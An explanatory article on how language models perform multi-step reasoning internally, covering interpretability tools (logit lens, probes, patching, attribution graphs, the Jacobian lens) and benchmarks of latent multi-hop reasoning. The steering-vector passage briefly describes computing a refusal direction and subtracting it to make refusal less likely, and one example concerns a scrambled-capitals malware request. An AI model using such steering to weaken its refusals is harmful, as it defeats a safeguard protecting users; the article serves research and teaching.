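# How language models reason in several steps and plan ahead internally

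## Layers, tokens and the tools for looking inside

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict how a text continues. Given the words "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", such a model will usually write "Austin". This seems to require two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. But "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model could produce the same answer by deriving "Texas" somewhere in its internal calculations or by taking a shortcut, such as associating Dallas with Austin because they often occur together in its training text.

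In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to tell such cases apart by reading a network's internal calculations and altering them while the network runs. Researchers call multi-step reasoning inside those calculations latent reasoning, to distinguish it from chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning a model writes out as text before its answer.

### One pass through the model

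Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks). "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts experiment on model internals. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model long used in research, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one next token.

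Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position instead of replacing the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself but every layer reads from it and adds to it. Its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state.

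A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately; according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, MLPs often do the retrieving of stored facts. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h for the hidden states that enter the layer, the whole computation is

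h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. It computes weights that determine which positions to read from, and it copies some of the information from those positions to the current one. A position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). It uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

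### Where a second step can happen

Suppose that in the Dallas question, a middle layer adds information representing "Texas" to the residual stream. Later layers can use it to look up the capital, and the pass outputs "Austin". Alternatively, the model can first write "Dallas is in Texas", which puts the token "Texas" in the input to the next passes. Both methods combine two facts, but under quite different constraints.

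Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 31 can use what layer 30 added, but layer 10 cannot, because it has already run. So if the model stores "the capital of Texas is Austin" only in layers below the one where "Texas" first appears, it cannot look up the capital in that pass. The same limit applies across token positions, because attention reads other positions at its own depth. A result that forms at layer 30 over the word "Dallas" is unavailable to layers 1 to 30 at every later position. The fixed number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass.

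Writing a token lifts the restriction, because the token enters the next pass at the bottom and the whole stack can work on it. But writing sends only the choice of one token back to the bottom layer, out of a hidden state of 1,600 numbers. Later passes can still use the remaining information in earlier hidden states, but only at the layer depth where it was computed or higher. Anyone can read "Texas" once the model has written it, but finding it when it exists only as a pattern of numbers takes special tools.

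### Reading hidden states

The simplest of these tools is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the final hidden state. The logit lens also applies it to earlier hidden states, to show which words the model would predict if, say, layer 20 were its last. On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, GPT-2's middle layers completed "an aut" with "oreceptor", and later layers changed this to the correct "oregressive". In the Dallas question, we would look for "Texas" at a middle layer.

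The same post gives an example of what the lens misses. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", yet the word shows up in the lens only in the very last layers. Until then, the model must have kept the information in a form that the unembedding matrix does not translate. Conversely, Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), corrects for how representations change between layers and gives readable words at earlier layers.

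Researchers can use a probe to look for information that no single word expresses. To build one for the Dallas case, a researcher would collect hidden states from one layer over many prompts about cities, label each with the city's U.S. state, and train a small classifier to predict the label. If the classifier succeeds on cities that were not in its training data, the hidden states at that layer carry information about the U.S. state.

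That inference needs care, because the probe is a trained model and may have memorised its labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a test in which Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which it could only memorise, and subtracted its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Linear probes tended to pass, but more flexible probes often scored well on both sets of labels, so their accuracy indicated little about the model. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property of interest, a problem that *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes from Levinstein and Herrmann. The same paper cautions that a probe's failure is weak evidence that information is absent, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot detect.

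Even if a probe passes every such check, it leaves open whether the model uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, whose study Belinkov also discusses, trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still recover the property. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists among the successes of probing a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues, in which probes recovered the correct answer from the hidden states of models that went on to output a false one.

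### Changing hidden states

To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers change that information and watch the output. Activation patching does this by copying a hidden state from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues use a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". They save the hidden state at layer 20 for the word "Tower", run the Colosseum prompt again, and replace a hidden state at the same layer with the saved one. The model then answers "Paris". The logit lens ranks "France" first for the saved state and "Paris" only third, so its top word is a poor guide to what this state does.

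What a patch reveals depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that process the language. For a two-step question about a city in Texas, a useful source is the same question about a city in California. If replacing the hidden state thought to hold "Texas" with the corresponding one from the California run changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", that hidden state matters to the answer.

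Copying a hidden state from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ when either of two components can produce the answer alone, because restoring one is enough but breaking one changes nothing. A patched state also contains everything that the layers below have computed, so a patch near the top of the stack, at the last position, just copies over the finished answer. Researchers therefore patch a range of layers and positions to see where the effect starts and where it moves.

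Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. For example, a model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablate one of them, backup heads that normally do little partly compensate. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so a small drop in performance after an ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. A large drop can also mislead, because zeros may put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

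A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to hidden states to push the model towards a behaviour. In the standard example, refusal, Arditi and colleagues computed a vector v by taking the average hidden state over prompts that a model refuses and subtracting the average over similar prompts that it answers. Replacing a hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, makes refusal more likely if α is positive and less likely if it is negative. Barez and colleagues treat a consistent effect as evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but not as an explanation of how the model normally produces it. The added vector may disturb several representations at once or work through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use, and a direction found on one set of prompts may fail on another.

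### Features and attribution graphs

Most of the tools so far require a researcher to guess what to look for. Attribution graphs are meant to generate those guesses. Single neurons are poor units for such graphs because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Each of its units, called features, reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the activity of many features at once, which pushes the network to use a few features that people can often label. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

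Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLPs. To study one prompt, they fix the attention weights at the original model's values for that prompt and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. With the attention weights and error terms fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another equals the first feature's activity times a constant weight. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows leading from the prompt to the output token. Pruning the weak parts removes about nine nodes in ten and loses roughly 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

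In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the correct position in the acronym, and the paths then join at features that promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it instead influences which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph leaves out.

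That omission is serious because it can hide the interesting part of the computation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the predicted "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". With the attention weights fixed in advance, the graph cannot show that attention picked out that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traces the answer to a feature marking option B as correct, but does not show how the model recognised 1945.

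The replacement model is also only an approximation. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of test cases, on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest predictions. The error terms make the two models agree on the prompt under study, but they have no interpretation, and sometimes they make up much of the graph. For a request to write malware in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error terms. Two models can also produce the same output through different mechanisms, so researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or boosting features in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but drifted apart with every further layer. This makes claims about several steps in a row harder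 to support, because those steps tend to span many layers.

Each graph also covers only a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call graphs "execution traces" in their report on replications by several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. They explain that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and estimate that it gave satisfying insight "for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The cases they published come from these successes, and they say that even there the findings capture a small fraction of what the model does. They offer the cases as existence proofs. A well-tested graph can establish that a model combined two facts on one prompt, but measuring how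 often models do so requires experiments over many prompts.

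## Answering a question that needs two facts

Researchers call each fact lookup in a question a hop, and the unstated answer that links two hops the bridge entity. In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the bridge entity is Texas. If r₁ stands for "the state containing" and r₂ for "the capital of", the correct answer is r₂(r₁(Dallas)). *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of questions with several hops, treats it as an open question whether language models generally apply r₁ and then r₂, or store the combined relation as one. Researchers have fairly direct evidence of which method a model uses for some individual questions.

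### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for this answer and sorted its features by hand into groups with related meanings. Some groups represent Dallas, Texas or the word "capital". Others are easier to describe by their effect on the output. The "say a capital" features make the names of capital cities more likely, and the "say Austin" features make "Austin" more likely.

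In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, while the "capital" features separately activate "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then promote "Austin" together. Another arrow runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". If the graph is right, the model combines two facts and also uses a shortcut in the same forward pass.

To test the graph on Claude itself, Lindsey and colleagues set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

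In the more telling experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the bridge entity. They made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a group of "California" features where "Texas" had been. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Other places worked too, although those that are not U.S. states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a computation about states.

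The prompt still said "Dallas", so the direct path to Austin was still available, but the answer followed the inserted state. This is good evidence that later layers look up the capital of whatever state the middle layers represent. The experiment does not measure how much each path contributes without intervention, because the researchers chose the intervention's strength. They also warn that their method holds features in the earlier layers at fixed values, which guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the internal effects. They therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's answers.

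### Earlier tests on thousands of questions

A year earlier, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, had looked for the two hops using 45,595 prompts of 52 types, which they built for the study. They tested LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their running example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, whose mother was named Lula.

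For the first hop they defined an entity recall score, which is the logit lens applied to one word. If x is the hidden state at some layer over the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'", and W_U is the unembedding matrix, then

recall score = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) W_U), read off at the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

A higher score means that the hidden state points more strongly towards the name. The score is hard to interpret alone, so Yang and colleagues compared it with the score for a prompt that does not describe Stevie Wonder, such as one about the singer of "Thriller" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model never worked out who the singer was, the original prompt should score higher about half the time. In the smallest model, it scored higher 71 per cent of the time against prompts with a different song and 63 per cent against prompts with a different relation,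 each measured at the layer where the percentage was highest.

The second hop needs a different test, because a model might represent Stevie Wonder without using that representation to identify his mother. The consistency score measures how closely the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt agree with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". When Yang and colleagues altered the hidden state to raise the recall score, the consistency score also rose in about 60 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent again expected by chance.

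Both effects occurred together in about 40 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent by chance. This difference doesn't by itself show that the effects are linked, since two unrelated effects with rates of 70 and 60 per cent would coincide 42 per cent of the time. The results varied widely between question types, and for up to 23 per cent of the types, both effects appeared in more than 80 per cent of the prompts.

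Larger models did clearly better on the first hop but not on the second. Yang and colleagues suggested that this might reflect a basic limitation of current architectures or training. One possible reason is that the bridge entity forms in a layer too late for the second lookup, which adding parameters does not automatically fix.

These scores are crude because they record only whether a number went up, not by how much, so even tiny increases count as successes. Yang and colleagues think the scores may also underestimate what the models do, since they cover only the first token of a name, at one position and one layer at a time. The study also did not try to show that the two-hop route determines the answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) points out that a model can get such questions right because the names often occur together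 in its training text.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the problem again with newer models and a better lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how the remaining layers transform a hidden state before the output.

Suppose we change the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. The final hidden states at that position and at later ones will change too, and for small changes the relationship is a simple matrix multiplication. The matrix is called the Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards:

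J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The second line multiplies a hidden state by the averaged matrix and treats the result as if it were the last layer's output. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The averaging is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from how the model is using that word in one particular text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates this average mathematically to the best possible linear readout. The two differ where the network is nonlinear or its hidden states are not Gaussian.

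Including later positions matters a great deal because a lens based only on the next word can easily miss a word that is likely to appear a little later. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it already retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago", even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word at that point.

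The tuned lens, an older method, also uses one matrix per layer, but researchers train it to match the model's eventual output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer, which makes it a poor tool for finding bridge entities.

The J-lens also supplies a direction for every token in the vocabulary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that a token's score is the inner product of the hidden state with that token's direction, apart from a rescaling. At any one place in the middle layers, only about 25 of these directions are active above chance. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that can be made by adding together a few of these directions with positive weights. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the hidden states.

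### Replacing a silent step

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant". Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the directions for these words, and V⁺ its pseudoinverse, which works out how much of each direction a hidden state h contains. Then

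c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where c is a pair of numbers, one for "spider" and one for "ant", and σ swaps them. Everything in h at right angles to both directions stays as it was. After this swap at every token position, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-hop questions, swapping in a random replacement from the same category made the matching new answer the model's top choice in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Sonnet almost always answers these questions correctly, so the figures do not estimate how often models combine facts on questions in general. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the model may have taken a shortcut in some trials, and in others the lens direction may have poorly matched the model's own representation.

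Swapping the intermediate concept (such as "spider" for "ant") took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"). We would expect this if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs. If the first swap worked only because the direction for "spider" contains a bit of "8", since the two words go together, both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

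Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state. To represent the bridge entity without using the J-lens, they averaged hidden states over several prompts that imply the same entity, such as China, in different ways, and subtracted the average over all entities. They split the result into a part inside the J-space, which held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space values fixed, its success rate fell to 6 per cent. Information outside the J-space therefore seems to have influenced the answer mostly by first entering the J-space.

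In longer chains of reasoning, the intermediate results appear one after another through the layers. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. With layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100, "21" reaches the top of the J-lens list at around layer 71, "42" about eight layers later, and "49" only in the final layers. Activation patching located the steps at the same depths.

In another test, Gurnee and colleagues checked whether different second hops use the same representation. They replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the correct one for China. Across 16 such relations, covering countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.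 The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that differ from those of the number tokens.

### What the model can do without it

If a model depends on the J-space to answer multi-step questions, it should fail at them when the J-space is removed. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any word the unmodified model was about to say, so that the removal wouldn't just block the answer. The strongest version of the removal brought accuracy on the two-hop questions close to zero.

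Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging the sentiment or grammar of a sentence, and finding answers in a passage. But it fell well below the much smaller Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and a simple cipher. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped far less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. This fits the idea that written steps can replace hidden ones.

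Without its J-space, Claude also did much worse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with no options to choose from. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore slightly oversimplifies when it includes recalling simple facts among the things Claude does without its J-space. Recall without the J-space may depend on whether the model has to produce the fact or only recognise it.

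A test with Spanish passages shows the division more precisely, because several tasks involved the same information. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model while it processed a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens in both cases, so a concept's appearance there does not show that the task depends on it.

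Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive automatic and those that break flexible. However, they say they cannot predict which kind a new task will be, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined as whatever does not need the J-space. Under that definition, calling a task automatic would not explain why it does not need the J-space.

### Objections to the lens and to the word "workspace"

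Nanda takes seriously the possibility that the model never does two hops. In the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", "champagne" might activate a general direction for Frenchness and "capital city" another direction, and the two might add up to "Paris". The model would then do both lookups in parallel, and "France" would show up in the lens only because it lies close to Frenchness. If so, swapping the country and swapping the city should work about equally well in the middle layers, but in Anthropic's experiments swapping the country worked much better there.

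Nanda finds this convincing, though one of his own results complicates it. He and two junior researchers repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, and largely succeeded, but the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he looked at. The parallel account may therefore be right for some questions in some models. It does little to explain the arithmetic example, where the intermediate values appear one after another.

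It also doesn't easily explain a case in which the model had to choose between A and B. According to the prompt, the model had chosen A before, the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and it should consider repeating its choice or switching. The J-lens showed words like "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt, and replacing one with the other reversed the choice. Nanda couldn't think of a good alternative explanation for that result.

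A more practical weakness is that the lens can show only single-token concepts. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the reader has to guess that they belong together. Many models split numbers into digits, so an intermediate result of twenty-two may have no token of its own. A bridge entity's absence from the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped the first hop. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate, so it might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating which is a property of which.

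The readout is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether there is nothing to find in those layers or the lens misses what is there. *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives some support to the second explanation, since changing how the Jacobian is calculated produced clearer early readouts and revealed relevant concepts that the original lens missed.

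How well the method works may also depend on the model. In *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested, and fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 barely helped. Too little data probably doesn't explain the result, because Nanda reports that as few as ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand on larger models. But GPT-2 is old and small, and Gurnee and colleagues had studied mainly large commercial models.

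The most prominent dispute is over the name "global workspace". Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see many parallels with the J-space. They also note that the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, which a forward pass lacks. In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, the blogger izaktait argues that this difference rules out the comparison, because without loops the J-space is only a label for a series of separate states between layers, none of which sends anything back.

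In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), Erik Hoel, who works on theories of consciousness, objects to the method. The J-lens selects whatever tends to influence the model's words, so he thinks finding that the J-space supports verbal report is not a discovery. This objection is fair for the experiments on verbal report but weaker for the two-hop questions, where the model never says "spider" and the swap changes a different word. Hoel also acknowledges that the property may be useful for multi-step reasoning.

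A commenter on Hoel's essay, who describes themselves as an AI researcher, goes further and says the paper shows only that a transformer keeps intermediate values in a small set of readable directions, and that many components reuse them. The commenter argues that any network that chains steps efficiently should do this, so calling it a "workspace" adds no predictions. Nanda declines to judge the analogy and uses the term "cognitive space" for where intermediate variables are kept.

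The term "intermediate variable" covers everything the experiments found for the question about the spider. "Workspace" also implies that many different second hops use the same shared representation. Replacing France with China supports this for countries, but swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials overall, so the claim is far from established for every kind of concept.

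## Telling composition from remembered answers

Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a model shows that it used an intermediate answer on that question. Researchers usually measure how often models do this by asking many two-hop questions and counting the correct answers, but a model can also answer correctly by taking a shortcut.

One common test set includes the question "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?" Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, counted 35,435 co-occurrences of "Twitter" and "United States of America" on Wikipedia. A model that has learned this association can answer without retrieving who runs the company. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to citizenship questions. Some descriptions also work as names. "On what day of the month was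 the 17th US president born?" looks like a two-hop question, but "the 17th US president" so often introduces Andrew Johnson that the model may process it as another name for him, which leaves only one fact to look up.

Correct answers of this sort are spurious successes. A test can also produce spurious failures, in which a model that can combine two facts still answers wrongly, perhaps because it misinterprets the format or recalls one of the facts only in certain wordings. Precautions against one error often make the other more likely.

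### The compositionality gap

The obvious first check is to ask about each fact separately. Press and colleagues did this in 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often knew both facts and still got the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap. Counting only the questions whose two facts the model knows,

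gap = 1 − (two-hop questions answered correctly) / (two-hop questions asked)

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the measurement on newer models with four kinds of task, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap shrank from 72 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 39 per cent at 405 billion, though an instruction-tuned version of the largest model did no better than the 70-billion one. Written reasoning helped by varying amounts. The gap was 41 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 31 per cent for its reasoning-trained relative R1, while it was 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 18 per cent for o4-mini.

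Some of these failures were probably spurious. The prompts showed ten solved examples, each just an input and an output, and left the model to infer what connected them. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter model came much closer to closing it.

The gap also doesn't show how a model reached its correct answers. A model with a gap of 39 per cent answers the other 61 per cent correctly, and any number of those answers may come from shortcuts. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later studies found that two-hop failures vary a lot between domains and settings. Some of that variation could arise because some sets of questions allow more shortcuts than others.

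### Removing the questions with shortcuts

SOCRATES, a question set from November 2024, was meant to measure composition without the shortcuts. Its designers carefully selected relations and facts, then dropped every question whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text. They would drop the Superstition question, for example, if some document mentioned both the song and Stevie Wonder's mother. They also removed questions that a model might answer by guessing or by using only part of the question.

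Latent composability is the share of the remaining two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without writing out intermediate steps, counting only questions for which it also gets each single fact right when asked separately. It equals one minus the compositionality gap on these questions, which have fewer shortcuts.

The best models reached about 80 per cent when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5 per cent when it was a year. Those scores are out of date, since they describe models from 2024, but the spread is too wide for any single figure to describe how well even those models combined facts. The first hop may be easier for countries because a person's or a company's name often hints at a country and hardly ever at a year. Text about countries is also full of statements such as "the capital of France is Paris", while a year is less often the subject of a fact. Gurnee and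 colleagues' swaps also worked best for countries.

### Questions that pass through a number

A question set from January 2026 makes shortcuts unlikely by linking unrelated facts through whole numbers. One of its questions is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Hardly any text would connect Tesla with radon in this way, so a model has probably learned only the two separate facts. Other questions use the number to identify a U.S. state by the order in which it joined the union, or add it to 1900 to get the year of a prize winner. A question might then add a third hop, to the state's flower or the winner's year of birth.

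Each template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one scores below 5 per cent. The templates also avoid phrases that work as names, like "the 17th US president". Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 per cent of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8 per cent of the combined questions when it could reason in writing, so missing facts are not the obstacle.

When models had to answer immediately, accuracy was much lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46 per cent of the two-hop questions and 18 per cent of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 17 and 5 per cent, the latter about what guessing could achieve. The older GPT-4 scored no more than 9.7 and 3.9 per cent. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. These figures are for prompts without filler tokens, which raise the strongest models' scores considerably.

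The Gemini results are somewhat less certain than the others because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. The test worked around this by supplying the start of the model's reply and counting any response that included reasoning as wrong. The service relaying the replies might have hidden some reasoning, which would inflate the scores. But hidden reasoning should also have helped on four-hop questions, where Gemini did no better than the other models. Supplying the start of the reply is an unusual format that could equally have lowered Gemini's scores.

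Even so, the two-hop result is hard to explain without composition. A model that relied only on guesses and remembered pairs should have scored close to 5 per cent, but Gemini scored 46 per cent.

### Later models in 2026

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off. Some of its questions chained up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and works. It excluded any chain in which two non-neighbouring entities were directly linked in Wikidata, or in which an entity's name contained the name of a later one. For each model, it also excluded chains containing a fact that the model did not know.

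DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12 per cent of four-hop questions. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94 per cent of three-hop questions. They evidently understood the questions, so their failures from memory must have come from retrieving the facts or linking them.

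The two-hop scores from memory may still include answers reached by shortcuts. Two terms can appear in the same paragraph even if Wikidata has no direct link between them. For example, an article about a film may give its director's year of birth, even if Wikidata connects the film to that year only through the director.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to go further than any of these. On a set of 24 newly written questions, it did at least as well as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on every one, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. One question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in a certain inventor's surname, the inventor being the one whose name Belgrade's airport bears. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30 per cent of them. Other versions of the question replaced "Belgrade" with longer and longer descriptions:

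| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Few airports are named after inventors, so Astra might sometimes have identified the inventor without working through the river and the city. But if it always did so, the longer versions should have been no harder than the short one. Guessing is also easier here than in the January set, because surnames vary little in length. The set has only 24 questions, and asking each one 20 or 50 times shows how reliably Astra answers those questions, but not how well it would answer others.

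### Correct answers with no visible middle step

Accuracy doesn't show how a model reached a particular answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore took questions that a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered correctly and used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result. They scored each layer by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the intermediate result is the lens's top word, 1/2 if it is second, and so on.

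When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym appeared clearly in the middle layers before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the lens showed no trace of the director, even though the model gave the right year and could name the director when asked. Across all tasks, 82 per cent of the correct answers had either a very weak trace of the intermediate result (a peak score below 0.1) or a strong one (at least 0.5). Tasks with stronger traces had only slightly higher accuracy.

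To check whether the traces affected the output, Khandelwal and Pavlick used activation patching between tasks that share a first step. They took a hidden state from a run translating the antonym of one word into German and put it into a run translating the antonym of another word into Spanish. If the state holds the first word's English antonym, the second run should translate that antonym into Spanish. The expected Spanish word rose in the model's ranking, but its German equivalent rose by about as much, so the patch had also carried over something about the target language or the finished German answer. The effects were smaller for other tasks.

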